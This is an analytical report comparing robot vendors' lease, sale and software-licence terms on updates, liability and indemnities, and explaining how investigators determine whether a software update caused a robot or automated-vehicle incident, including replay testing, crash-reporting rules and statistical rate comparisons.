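Three of the documents concern robots that customers rent. United Robotics Group's *Lease and Service Conditions ("Robot as a Service")* (2024) date from October of that year, and the German company still applies them to its current rental offer, according to its *Legal Terms* web page. American integrator RobotLAB's *Terms and Conditions* are undated but were online in August 2026. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) cover a four-legged industrial robot, and the current version dates from December 11, 2025.

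The rest are sale contracts and software licenses. The current version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) is dated December 11, 2025. Its *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Subscription* (2024), in a version dated June 23, 2025, cover the software that manages a fleet of the company's robots. PickNik, a Colorado company that makes software for robot arms, has a *Master Service Agreement* (2022) dated October 3, 2022, and *Terms and Conditions* (2025) dated April 25, 2025. The *General Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2021) of ANYbotics, a Swiss robot maker, date from November 2021.

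Five companies are too few to show how common any clause is, and companies that publish their terms may differ from those that don't. A large customer, such as a retailer that rents 2,000 robots, will also negotiate changes to the published terms, and nobody outside the deal sees the result. A vendor may also warn its customers about updates even if its contract doesn't require it.

The standard terms differ in how easily a negotiated promise can override them. At United Robotics Group, anything agreed in the quote overrides the standard conditions. At PickNik, the standard terms prevail unless the quote expressly states otherwise. Boston Dynamics' Orbit terms override the sales order, so a notice period written only into the order might have no effect.

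### Who may change the robot

United Robotics Group has the broadest power to make updates. Clause 7.1 lets it make any update or change to the robots that it considers necessary, without the customer's consent. It cannot raise the fee for this unless the customer needed the change. Under clause 1.2, the functions of the service depend on the state of the software and may change over time. Changing the contract itself, unlike updating the robots, requires a document signed by both parties.

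The customer must give the company time and access for updates and maintenance. The customer pays no rent while the company installs an update but keeps paying during maintenance, which the contract defines as keeping the robots in the agreed condition. A bug fix could count as either, so whether the customer owes rent during the fix depends on how it is classified. The company does not compensate lost profits in either case.

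Boston Dynamics has a narrower power over the cloud version of Orbit, which it may update to fix a high-severity bug or vulnerability. No other vendor in the group ties its right to install updates to a specific purpose. A customer could argue that Boston Dynamics needs the customer's agreement for other changes, though this is not in the terms.

The Boston Dynamics lease for the robot itself has no clause on updates. The company keeps ownership and must give ten days' written notice before it inspects a leased robot at the customer's premises, but the lease sets no notice period for new software. The lease also bars both sides from using trade custom or past dealings to interpret it, so a customer that had chosen its own update dates for three years could not rely on that practice if the company began choosing them.

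RobotLAB's subscription includes software updates and remote monitoring, but its terms don't specify when updates arrive or who approves them. RobotLAB promises notice before it changes the contract, and 30 days' notice before it raises the fee at renewal. The manufacturer's terms also apply to nearly every robot RobotLAB supplies, so the rules on updates may be in those terms instead.

RobotLAB's closest thing to a refusal clause is a separate release on the same page that concerns maps. A customer that declines to let RobotLAB remap its site and edits the map itself releases RobotLAB from responsibility, even for bodily harm or death. The release would not apply to a customer that refused the new map but left the old one unchanged.

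PickNik leaves installation to the customer but sets a deadline. The 2022 agreement required customers with permanent licenses to install each update within 30 days, while PickNik could update its online service automatically. The 2025 terms drop the online service and allow 90 days for installation. A customer that misses this deadline is no longer eligible for support. To restore lapsed support, a customer must pay the fees for the missed years as well as the current one.

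Both versions also exclude all liability for any release except the newest. If a customer tests an update for three weeks before installing it, PickNik accepts no liability for the old release the customer runs in the meantime. If updates came every eight weeks, the customer would be in that position for almost 20 weeks a year. During the 90 days the customer keeps its support but not its claims against PickNik, so the safest choice under the contract is to install each update at once without testing it.

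ANYbotics' terms of sale have no update clause, but they require the customer to follow any instructions the company issues "from time to time", which would probably cover an instruction to install new software. Licenses for software other than the operating system expire after 12 months unless the parties extend them, so a customer that owns its robot can still lose some of the robot's functions.

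| Terms | Who may install updates | Notice of updates | Refuse, delay or go back | May functions change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Robotics Group, lease, October 2024 | Vendor, without consent | No clause | No right to refuse; no clause on delay or going back | Yes |
| RobotLAB, subscription, undated | Updates included; no clause on who installs them | No clause | No clause, except on maps | No clause |
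| Boston Dynamics, Spot lease, December 2025 | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Boston Dynamics, Spot sale, December 2025 | No clause | No clause | No clause | Vendor may disable functions after certain prohibited uses |
| Boston Dynamics, Orbit, June 2025 | Vendor, for serious bugs and vulnerabilities in the cloud version | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| PickNik, October 2022 | Vendor for the online service; customer for installed software | No clause | Installed software: 30 days to install | No clause |
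| PickNik, April 2025 | Customer | No clause | 90 days before support ends; no clause on going back | Only trial software, without notice |
| ANYbotics, sale, November 2021 | No clause | No clause | No clause | Some licenses expire after 12 months |

### Warranties, caps and indemnities

If an update makes a robot worse, the customer's main remedy is a repair. Boston Dynamics warrants that a leased Spot will be free of substantial defects "in material and workmanship" that materially affect the performance described in the user guide. The company chooses whether to repair or replace the robot. If it does neither within 30 days, either side may end the lease, and the customer gets back any prepaid rent.

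This warranty is easier to apply to a broken leg joint than to a faulty software update. The sale terms list software as part of the product, but the lease's definition names only robots, accessories and services, so a renter might have to argue that the warranty covers software. Under the sale terms, falls caused by Spot's surroundings are not defects, so a buyer whose robot falls more often after an update would have to show that the software caused the falls.

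ANYbotics warrants that a robot will match the specifications in its user documentation, which the company may amend. If the company slowed the robot down and changed the manual to match, it could argue that the robot still conformed. The customer could respond that the warranty refers to the documentation supplied with the robot. Either way, the customer has to prove the defect, and must report a hidden defect within eight days of discovering it.

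Orbit customers get a credit of 10% of the quarterly fee if the cloud service's uptime falls below 99%, and 20% if it falls below 95%. A 90-day quarter has 2,160 hours, so the service can be down for more than 21 hours before customers receive a credit. Scheduled upgrades do not count as downtime, however long they last.

Contracts deal with injuries mainly through indemnities and caps. An indemnity is a promise to pay claims that outsiders bring against the other party, and a cap is the most that a party will pay. Boston Dynamics indemnifies its renters against claims for injuries, but only to the extent that defects in the robot "exclusively" caused them. If an update lengthened a robot's stopping distance and the robot hit a worker on a dusty floor, the company could argue that the dust contributed, so the defect was not the exclusive cause. A court might still split the damages, since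 the clause also contains the words "to the extent".

In return, the customer gives Boston Dynamics a broader indemnity. It covers claims for injuries caused by the customer's use of the robot that the company's own indemnity does not cover, except to the extent that they arise from the company's negligence or misconduct. The customer must also carry liability insurance, while the lease does not require Boston Dynamics to carry any. In most American states, injured employees cannot sue their employer for negligence, so they sue the robot's maker instead. The indemnity can then make the employer, as the customer, pay part of the cost.

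Even when the company's indemnity applies, the cap limits what the customer can recover to the amount it paid in the 12 months before the event. Suppose a business rents 40 robots at $1,000 a month each, pays monthly, and owes an injured visitor $3 million. After a full year, the most it could recover from a vendor with such a cap is $480,000. If the accident happens after two monthly payments, the limit is $80,000. The cap is lowest when the robots are new to the site and the customer knows least about them. The customer's own liability has no equivalent limit.

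United Robotics Group's contract sets no fixed sum for its liability. The company accepts liability for intent, gross negligence and any culpable breach of duty that injures someone, but not for lost profits or lost production. German law restricts how far standard terms can limit liability for injuries, which probably explains much of the difference. If a robot injures an outsider and both parties are liable, the customer indemnifies the company unless the harm is attributable to the company under the contract's liability terms.

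PickNik's indemnity covers only claims that its software infringes someone's patent, copyright or trade secret. The company also disclaims liability for any use of the software, which it supplies solely as it relates "generally to robotic theories". In a separate release, RobotLAB asks customers to give up claims for injury and death, even those caused by its own negligence. The law limits how far such waivers can restrict an injured person's own claim, but they also affect who ultimately pays.

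| Terms | Who keeps the site safe | Vendor's cap | Customer indemnifies vendor for | Vendor indemnifies customer for | Customer's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Robotics Group | Customer | No fixed sum; foreseeable damage for slight negligence | Harm to outsiders where both are liable, unless attributable to the vendor | No clause | Repair of defects; no rent during updates |
| RobotLAB | Customer | Amount paid for the product or service | Misuse and outsiders' claims related to its operations | No clause | Depends on the support plan |
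| Boston Dynamics, Spot lease | Customer, through trained users and safeguards | Payments in the last 12 months | Injuries from its use that the vendor's indemnity does not cover | Injuries caused exclusively by defects; intellectual property claims | Repair or replacement; exit after 30 days |
| Boston Dynamics, Spot sale | Customer must follow the guide | Payments in the last 12 months or the price, whichever is greater | As in the lease | As in the lease | Repair or replacement |
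| Boston Dynamics, Orbit | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause | Credits for downtime |
| PickNik, 2022 and 2025 | No clause; customer installs and integrates | Fees in the last 12 months | Its own modification or misuse | Intellectual property claims only | Correction of errors that PickNik can reproduce |
| ANYbotics | Customer must follow the manual and the law | Price of the product, except for intent or gross negligence | Breach of its own obligations | No clause | Correction, repair or replacement |

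### How safety and control end up with different parties

Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example rents its 40 carriers on United Robotics Group's terms, and the company raises their top speed from 1.2 to 1.8 m/s. Clause 7.1 permits this without the warehouse's consent. The carriers now need almost two meters to stop, but their scanners monitor only 1.5 meters ahead.

Clause 4.1 makes the warehouse responsible for a safe operating environment and for obeying workplace safety law. Clause 5.8 requires it to make sure the service endangers nobody on its premises. But the warehouse cannot reduce the robots' speed itself, because clauses 4.3 and 5.3 forbid it to modify the robots or their software without the company's consent. It can close the aisles to people or switch the carriers off. Clause 14 lets it withhold payment for carriers it considers too dangerous to use, but only if its claim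 is undisputed or a court has upheld it.

If a carrier then hits a picker, the outcome depends on whether the company was at fault. A company that knew of the 1.5-meter field and raised the speed anyway would probably have to pay. A company that tested the update properly, on a floor with room for a longer field, could argue that it did nothing wrong. The accident happened because the new software didn't suit an old building, and the contract makes the building the customer's responsibility.

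Each of these clauses is reasonable by itself. The vendor owns the robots and wants to keep their software current and stop customers from tampering with it, and the warehouse knows its own aisles better than the vendor does. But the contract does not link the clauses, for example by requiring the vendor to tell the warehouse the new stopping distance before the speed changes. The vendor may issue new safety instructions, but the warehouse then has to follow them, so an instruction to keep people three meters away would add to the warehouse's duties.

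This problem is more serious for European customers who use Spot's optional arm. Boston Dynamics classes the arm as partly completed machinery, and the customer agrees to carry out a conformity assessment for the planned uses before putting the arm into service. That assessment covers the software the arm had at the time. Neither the lease nor the sale terms require Boston Dynamics to tell the customer when a later version changes something the assessment relied on.

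### The vendor's reasons

Joel Collins, chief legal officer of the warehouse robot rental company Locus Robotics, gives the vendor's view in *Legal Considerations for Robots-as-a-Service (RaaS) in Warehousing* (2025). He presents continuous updates as a benefit of renting because every customer gets the latest features without an upgrade project or an extra fee, and the customer's technical staff have less to do. He also argues that better software helps both vendor and customer. He quotes no clause from a Locus contract.

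The strongest reason for updating everyone together is the cost of supporting many versions at once. Suppose a vendor releases an update every two weeks. If customers may wait up to two weeks to install each one, the vendor must support two versions at a time. If they may wait 90 days, as PickNik's customers can, it must support about seven. Customers who update promptly help pay for this support through their fees.

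A vendor that needs nobody's permission can repair a dangerous fault in every robot overnight, while one that has to collect 300 signatures will still be waiting for some of them weeks later. Unpatched robots also endanger other customers if an attacker can reach the shared server through them.

These arguments justify letting the vendor decide which versions exist and install urgent repairs without asking, but they do not justify withholding notice from the customer, since sending an email would take the vendor little effort. The claim that updates reduce the customer's work is also only partly true. Collins lists testing and staff training among the services covered by the one-time implementation fee, but the updates continue for years. If they change how the robots move, the site has to repeat some of that testing and training itself.

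### What lawyers advise customers to ask for

Lawyers on both sides accept that responsibility should follow control. *Robotics and Robot*, by Stephens Scown, a British law firm that advises robotics companies, recommends assigning liability for each element of the system, including hardware, software and data, to whoever controls it. It also lists control of changes, including updates, among the key terms of a rental contract. If responsibility followed control, a vendor that installs updates alone would accept liability for their effects. Few of the published terms come close to that.

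*Connected robots, connected risk* (2026), by the Canadian firm MLT Aikins, warns that a software update can affect the likelihood and severity of an accident, and recommends dividing responsibilities by contract before an incident.

The advice most relevant to updates comes from *The AI-Driven Evolution of Robotics* (2026), by the American firm Seyfarth. It recommends extending service levels, which traditionally cover uptime and maintenance, to algorithm accuracy and model updates. It also advises customers to seek audit rights, prompt repair of safety-critical defects, and exceptions to the usual cap for safety-critical failures.

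Other checklists cover updates only indirectly, if at all. Morgan Lewis' *Top Considerations of Robotic Use in Warehouse Agreements* (2026) concerns contracts between warehouses and the businesses whose goods they store. It raises the questions of whether a software error counts as the warehouse's negligence and whether a software failure excuses the warehouse as an event beyond its control. A warehouse on United Robotics Group's terms could truthfully say that it had no control over the update. But if it had promised its own customer a delivery time without an exception for such failures, it would owe compensation for a late delivery that it could not recover from the vendor, whose terms exclude liability for lost profits. Loeb & Loeb's short note *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* discusses data, privacy and employment law in robot contracts, but not updates.

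None of these firms proposes giving customers the right to test or refuse an update. Their advice is mostly about who pays if something goes wrong, but whether the robot stops in time matters more to the people in the aisles.

### Clauses that would match duty to control

A notice clause should require the vendor to give the site two weeks' notice of an update, with the old and new value of every number that changes, so that the site can do its impact assessment. If the vendor cannot quantify the effects of a retrained model, it should say so in the notice and describe what it tested. The vendor could release an emergency repair immediately and give notice the same day.

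A trial clause would give the site a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, to test an update on some of its robots before the rest receive it. PickNik instead treats software as accepted on delivery, before anyone has run it on the customer's robot. The clause should also state what the customer's sign-off means, because a vendor could otherwise answer an injury claim by pointing out that the customer had tested and approved the update. Sign-off should confirm only that the robots suit the customer's building, and the vendor should remain responsible for faults that a reasonable site test would not reveal.

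A veto needs limits, or the vendor would end up supporting a different version for every customer. The site could refuse an update only if the trial violated a limit in its risk assessment or revealed a new hazard, and it would have to send the vendor the measurements. The vendor could then install the update with the old speed and field settings, keep the site on the previous version with security patches for six months, or let the customer leave without a penalty.

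The exit right matters because leaving is expensive. RobotLAB charges three months' fees for early termination and the whole first year's fees to a customer that leaves during that year. Locus requires a commitment of at least three years. Without an exit right, a vendor could wait out the six months, knowing the customer had to stay.

The veto should not cover security patches or repairs of known dangers. The site could still switch the robots off until it had checked such a repair, and a fair contract would suspend the rent in the meantime. United Robotics Group already charges no rent while it installs an update, so it would only have to extend the rent-free period by a day or two for the site's own test.

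Rollback would work best as the vendor's duty. If the customer reports within 30 days that an update has made the robots less safe, the vendor would have to either restore the previous behavior within a day, keeping security patches in place, or stop the robots and suspend the rent. One customer cannot roll back a server that others use, so for software on a shared server, the contract should require the vendor to keep the previous behavior available as a setting.

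Each site also needs its own record of which software ran on which robot. The vendor would supply a list of each machine's software version, safety settings and installation time, and would keep the logs for several years. At present, information mostly goes from customers to vendors. ANYbotics, for example, requires customers to give it log data and to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions immediately, but these terms do not require it to tell its other customers what it learns.

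The indemnity should cover harm "to the extent" that an update caused it, without the word "exclusively". If a court attributed 70% of an injury to the update's longer stopping distance and 30% to a dusty floor, the vendor would pay 70%. If the vendor changed a robot's behavior without the promised notice, it should have to prove that the update did not contribute to the harm, since it holds most of the evidence. If the site received notice but skipped its trial, the site should be liable for the harm that the trial would have prevented.

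This indemnity would need a separate, higher cap, because 12 months' rent is small compared with the cost of a serious injury. Customers commonly ask for a multiple of the fees, according to an article on AI vendor contracts in the National Law Review. Vendors can fairly object that a start-up earning $1,000 a month from a robot cannot promise to pay millions. Insurance would solve much of this problem. The contract could set the cap at the amount of the vendor's liability cover and require the vendor to maintain that cover, as Boston Dynamics already requires of its renters. The premium would raise the rent, but vendors that do poor testing should pay higher premiums, which would give them a reason to improve.

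A workshop with six rented robots has little chance of negotiating all this. The *National Law Review* article suggests that when a vendor refuses an indemnity, the customer should use the refusal to ask for something else, such as human checks on the system's output. For a small site, the best things to ask for are notice of updates and version records. The vendor already knows what it changed and when, so it can provide both with little effort. Without them, the site cannot tell that it needs a new braking test.

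## Finding out whether an update caused an incident

An injury soon after an update is weak evidence against the update. If a robotaxi company updates its fleet every two weeks, every crash happens within two weeks of an update. An investigator has to answer three questions, in this order:

1. Which version of the code, learned model, map and settings was the machine running?
2. Would the previous version have acted differently in the same situation?
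3. Did a person, the site or another system contribute?

If there have been many similar incidents, the investigator can also compare how often they happened before and after the update.

### Which version was running

To find out whether an update caused an incident, an investigator needs to know what the machine was running at the time, which the release date alone does not show. During a staged rollout, a fleet runs two versions at once, and a machine may return to the old one automatically. An engineer can also change a map or a feature flag without modifying the code. The investigator needs both the vendor's server records of what it sent to the machine and the machine's own record of what it installed, because installations sometimes fail.

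A complete record would list the code version, a fingerprint of the model's weights, the map, the calibration, the flags and the safety settings, with the time each took effect. If the machine relies on a model on the vendor's server, the record also has to identify which model was in use at the time of the incident.

Outsiders usually know far less. A Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. In July 2026 the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the car's driver assistance. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* called the system Autopilot, while Campbell's (2026) *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* called it Full Self-Driving. Those are different Tesla products, so readers could not tell which product was on, or which release of it.

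Cars approved under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, carry an automated-driving recorder that stores the time of events such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over. The relevant software must be identifiable for each event. A manufacturer can meet this requirement with the RXSWIN, but that number does not have to change with every update, so the recorder could show the same number for both the 60-meter and the 40-meter lane-change models.

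Version labels work even less well for robots that learn after delivery. Qin and colleagues point out that a fingerprint of the weights is out of date as soon as the robot learns something. They propose a signed, append-only history of every change, tied to a fixed statement of what the robot may do. An investigator could then find out what the robot was allowed to do when it acted, but not how its weights would have behaved. The vendor would have to save copies of the weights at regular intervals to make that possible.

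A routine update can also destroy evidence. On a machine with two storage areas, the next release overwrites the older of the two stored versions. In October 2025, Jeep's repair began installing automatically the day after the faulty release, so some cars that lost drive power on Friday were probably running the restored version by Sunday. A vendor that learns of an injury should therefore stop all updates to that machine at once, and the site or owner should keep it out of service until someone has copied its data.

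### What the recorders keep

Almost all new American cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. In 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised its frequency from 2 readings a second to 10. The agency added no requirement to record what driver-assistance systems were doing.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how missing vehicle data can limit an investigation. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia at more than 70 mph. Three people died. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and the NTSB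 never found the reason. The data the car sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the impact.

In Philadelphia the module worked as designed and kept two seconds of data from before the crash. At 72 mph a car covers about 65 meters in that time. The camera images had very low resolution and were taken only once per second. The car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles, and the short recording made it hard to tell whether that car had hidden them from the Ford until the last moment.

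Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to open one module. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and the police could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

The NTSB recommended in 2017 that regulators define and require such data. NHTSA put a related proposal on its agenda in 2024 and dropped it in 2025. The NTSB now wants every new American car with combined driver assistance to record at least whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. The list omits the software version, which it should include. According to the NTSB, the European Union already requires new passenger cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The same model may therefore yield much better evidence after a crash in Germany than after one in Texas.

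American law treats the data in an EDR as the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others need consent, a court order or another legal ground, such as a federal safety investigation, to retrieve it. This does not help an owner who wants the much richer data on the vendor's servers. The table shows who usually holds each item.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
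| Version and installation records | Vendor, with a partial copy on the machine | NHTSA and NTSB; California's DMV for robotaxis; courts |
| Event data recorder | Owner of the vehicle | Federal investigators; police with a court order or consent |
| Driving logs and raw sensor data | Vendor | NHTSA and NTSB for vehicles; courts; a site only if its contract allows it |
| Old software versions and replay tools | Vendor | NHTSA can demand results; no rule gives outsiders routine access to the tools |
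| Outside video, such as school bus cameras | School districts, businesses, bystanders | Police and courts; many holders give it voluntarily |
| Risk assessment, braking tests, floor and rack changes | Site operator and integrator | Workplace inspectors; courts |

### Replaying the scene through both versions

Counterfactual replay runs the recorded scene through the software the machine was using and then through the previous version. Vendors already have the tools for this because they use replay to test candidate releases.

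Suppose a robotaxi has driven past a stopped school bus. Engineers first replay the sensor data through the software version that was on the car. If that version stays behind the bus in the replay, the replay is missing something, perhaps a delay in the car's computer, so they cannot yet use it to compare versions. Once the replay reproduces the event, they run the previous version on the same data, with the map, model and settings it used.

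One run of each version is not enough, because small differences in timing can change what the software does. Engineers can run each version through the scene a hundred times with slight variations. If the new version passes the bus in 90 runs and the old one in 5, then at least (90 − 5)/90, or 94%, of the new version's passes would not have happened with the old version. If both pass it in 90 runs, the update did not cause the problem and rolling it back would not help. The vendor still has to repair the defect, which predates the update.

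As in release testing, the recorded traffic does not react once the two versions behave differently. This hardly matters for the school bus, because the old version would have waited instead of passing it, and no further simulation is needed. It matters much more if the old version would have braked in dense traffic, because engineers then have to simulate how the car behind would have responded.

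Where the replay starts also affects the answer. If it starts ten minutes before a crash, the old version might take another street and never meet the cyclist. This would show that the crash was avoidable, but not that the old version was any better around cyclists. It makes more sense to start a few seconds before the hazard appears and report whether an earlier or later start changes the result.

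Investigators sometimes ask whether a newer version would have prevented an incident. The NTSB concluded that both Ford crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight*. The board also found that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary car at night and at highway speed. If so, the choice of version did not determine whether people died, and weaknesses common to both versions, such as poor driver monitoring, matter more.

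A technician can often physically re-create an incident involving a robot. The warehouse carrier's update raised its top speed from 1.2 to 1.8 m/s. If a picker stepped out 1.5 meters ahead of the carrier, only the new version would have hit the picker. If the picker stepped out one meter ahead, both versions would have hit, the old one at about 0.5 m/s and the new one at 1.7 m/s, so the update did not cause the collision but made it much worse. A camera on the warehouse wall may be the only record of where the picker stepped out.

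### People, sites and other systems

An update can contribute to an accident without being its only cause. Investigators usually work by ruling out possible causes. In the Ford cases, the NTSB ruled out mechanical faults, the road, the weather and the Ford drivers' licensing. In San Antonio, it also ruled out the Ford driver's intoxication and unfamiliarity with the car.

The San Antonio driver looked at the road for about one of the last five seconds before the crash. He told the police and Ford representatives that he had often glanced at the car's screen for directions to a charging station. BlueCruise had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He contributed to the crash, and so did Ford's monitoring software, which let a brief glance at the road reset its timer, so he could keep looking back at the screen.

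Replay cannot show how an update changes drivers' behavior. If an update makes driver assistance smoother, for example, drivers may start to trust it and look away more. In a replay, the recorded driver is equally distracted with either version, so the update appears harmless. Detecting the effect would require comparing many drivers before and after the update.

Replay can also be misleading when a remote helper was involved. When a Waymo assistant wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals, any software version that followed such answers would have driven on. Replaying the old and new versions with that answer would suggest that the update was not the cause, but it would not show whether the old version would have sent the question to the assistant at all.

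At a worksite, the investigator should ask what else changed in the week of the update. Suppose a smaller update raises the carriers' speed from 1.2 to 1.4 m/s, and in the same week a new floor polish cuts their braking from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s². The protective field is still 1.5 meters long. The table gives the stopping distance for each combination.

| | Old floor | Polished floor |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, 1.2 m/s | 1.08 m | 1.32 m |
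| New version, 1.4 m/s | 1.35 m | 1.68 m |

The carrier can still stop in time after either change alone, but with both it overruns the field. The vendor could truthfully say that its update was safe on the floor the integrator had tested, and the warehouse that the polish had been safe with the old software. An investigator who tested only the new version on the polished floor would find the failure but not its cause. Finding the cause requires testing both software versions on the floor with and without the polish, and these four tests take perhaps an afternoon.

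### Who has to report incidents

An investigation can begin only if someone outside the vendor learns of the incident. In the United States, the main source of this information is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025. It requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system, or driver assistance that controls both steering and speed, was on within the 30 seconds before the crash.

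Companies have five days after learning of a crash to report it if someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

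The order covers only crashes. Waymo did not have to report the known cases of its vehicles passing school buses, because it knew of no collisions in them. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reports of near misses would add to the burden on companies.

NHTSA's crash report form has a field for the version of the automation, but the public may not see what the company enters. Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version, whether the vehicle was within its operating scope, and the narrative of the crash. A company has to justify each claim, and NHTSA can reject it. In the meantime, the public copy shows a redaction notice.

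Even an unredacted answer may not identify the release. The order describes the version field as a name, such as a trade name, so Waymo could plausibly answer "5th Generation ADS" for a car running either the faulty August release or the one before it. Companies also don't have to update the version field when they learn something new. Outsiders therefore generally cannot count crashes per release. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. The case for publishing an exact release number is even stronger, because it reveals almost nothing to competitors except how often the company updates.

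A company only has to report crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that can monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report their crashes. That could tempt manufacturers to collect less data. The NTSB's proposal avoids this problem by requiring new cars with combined driver assistance to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.

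NHTSA considered the comments and kept the order unchanged in May 2026, though it plans to turn the order into a regulation. It declined to require independent verification, fleet mileage or information about remote fixes, leaving the fixes to the recall records. Those records cover fixes that companies call recalls, but not those they call improvements. A separate planned rule on the performance of automated driving systems may add metrics to track safety outcomes, according to the regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office.

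China requires faster reports. A carmaker has 48 hours to report an accident that happens while combined driver assistance is in use, or 24 hours if the accident causes injury, death or a major social impact. According to CMS, the deadline is counted from the time of the accident, so a carmaker that learned of a crash two weeks later, as Ford did, would already have missed it. The report must include the status of the driver assistance, EDR records, the car's recall and repair history, a preliminary view of the cause and planned remedies. CMS does not list the software version separately, but officials can compare the accident date with the carmaker's update filings.

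Chinese carmakers also report every quarter on events without a crash, such as the system switching itself off after a fault. These reports include the number of equipped cars and the system's operating time and mileage, so officials can calculate rates. NHTSA can do this only after asking a company for its mileage.

Reporting on workplace robots is much more limited. American employers must tell OSHA of a work-related death within 8 hours and of a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. The robot's vendor has no matching duty to OSHA, and the employer may not know which software the robot was running. Private incident registers rely largely on news reports. Even for NHTSA's query into Waymo's school bus recall, The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* lists three press reports and no document from the regulator.

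From January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require new machines to support a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, kept for five years after each upload. It will also require software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year. National authorities can obtain both with a reasoned request, but only to check that the machine complies. The regulation gives an injured worker or the warehouse no right to see these records. A vendor might also leave updates to its traffic planner out of the log by arguing that the planner is not safety software.

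| Rule | Who reports | When | Is the software version included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Named vehicle and technology companies | 5 days after notice; monthly for minor crashes of automated vehicles | As a name, which the company may claim is confidential |
| China, accidents | Carmaker | 48 hours, or 24 for the gravest | Not listed separately |
| China, other events | Carmaker | Quarterly and yearly | Not listed separately |
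| US workplace rules | Employer | 8 or 24 hours | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Nobody routinely; authorities may ask for the log | Log kept for five years | Yes, for safety software |

### Comparing rates before and after

When a fleet has had several similar incidents, an investigator can test whether their rate changed with the update. Suppose x₁ incidents occurred in the m₁ miles before the update and x₂ in the m₂ miles after it. If the rate did not change, each incident was equally likely to fall on any of the miles, so the chance that it fell after the update is m₂/(m₁ + m₂). The number of incidents after the update then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in x₁ + x₂ tosses of a biased coin.

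Take an illustrative case with 12 events in 14 million miles before an update and 5 in 10 million miles after it. The rate fell from 0.86 to 0.50 per million miles, or by 42%. With no real change, each of the 17 events had a 10/24 chance, about 42%, of falling in the later period. The expected later count is about 7, and the probability of 5 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(17, k) × (10/24)ᵏ × (14/24)¹⁷⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to 5 ≈ 0.22.

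If the underlying rate had not changed, the fleet would therefore show a drop at least this large about one time in five. The 95% range for the new rate is from about one-sixth to almost 1.8 times the old rate. The data are consistent with a repair that worked very well, did nothing or made things somewhat worse.

The vendor would have needed 2 or fewer later events to bring the probability below the usual 5% threshold. Even if the update had halved the rate, 10 million miles would produce 4.3 events on average, and 2 or fewer only about 20% of the time. A probability of 0.22 is therefore poor evidence either that the repair worked or that it failed.

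More driving would be of limited help. If the later rate stayed at exactly 0.50 per million miles, 14 million miles would produce 7 events on average, and 12 or more about 5.3% of the time. So even with unlimited later miles, the probability would stay above 5%, because 12 early events are too few to estimate the old rate precisely. An investigator would have to add evidence from replay or count a more frequent warning sign, such as hard braking near buses.

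### Staged rollouts as natural experiments

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something besides the software changed. During a staged rollout, vehicles running the old and new versions drive in the same weeks, so the season or the traffic is less likely to explain a difference between them. The same binomial test applies, with the miles driven on each version in place of the miles driven before and after the update.

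The vendor has to choose the first cars to update at random, or at least match them with cars that drive in the same cities and for the same hours. If it updates its quietest city first, the new version will look safer than it is. It also has to record when each car installs the update, because the comparison depends on knowing which miles each car drove on which version.

Waymo's school bus repair shows the limits of comparing software versions during a rollout. Its cars received the new software between November 5 and 17, 2025, while the fleet drove about two million miles a week. If cars on the old and new versions each drove half the miles in that period, each group drove about 1.7 million. At 0.84 citations per million miles, a group with no improvement would still have about a one-in-four chance of receiving no citations. Those 12 days were therefore too short to show that even a perfect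 repair had worked, and Waymo would have been wrong to leave half its cars unrepaired just to get better statistics.

An update that doesn't fix anything poses no such dilemma. The carmaker could give the 40-meter lane-change model to a random half of its cars for three months. Crashes would still be too rare to compare, but each time a car changed lanes with another approaching from behind, the carmaker could measure how hard the approaching car braked. Thousands of these measurements would reveal a difference within days.

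### What else can change the count

School buses do not run in summer, so a repair to how robotaxis respond to them would appear to work perfectly if it were installed in June. Winter brings ice and early darkness, and a robotaxi company may expand to new streets or change its operating hours in the same month as an update. An investigator can reduce these problems by comparing the same months of different years, or by counting events per encounter with a school bus instead of per mile.

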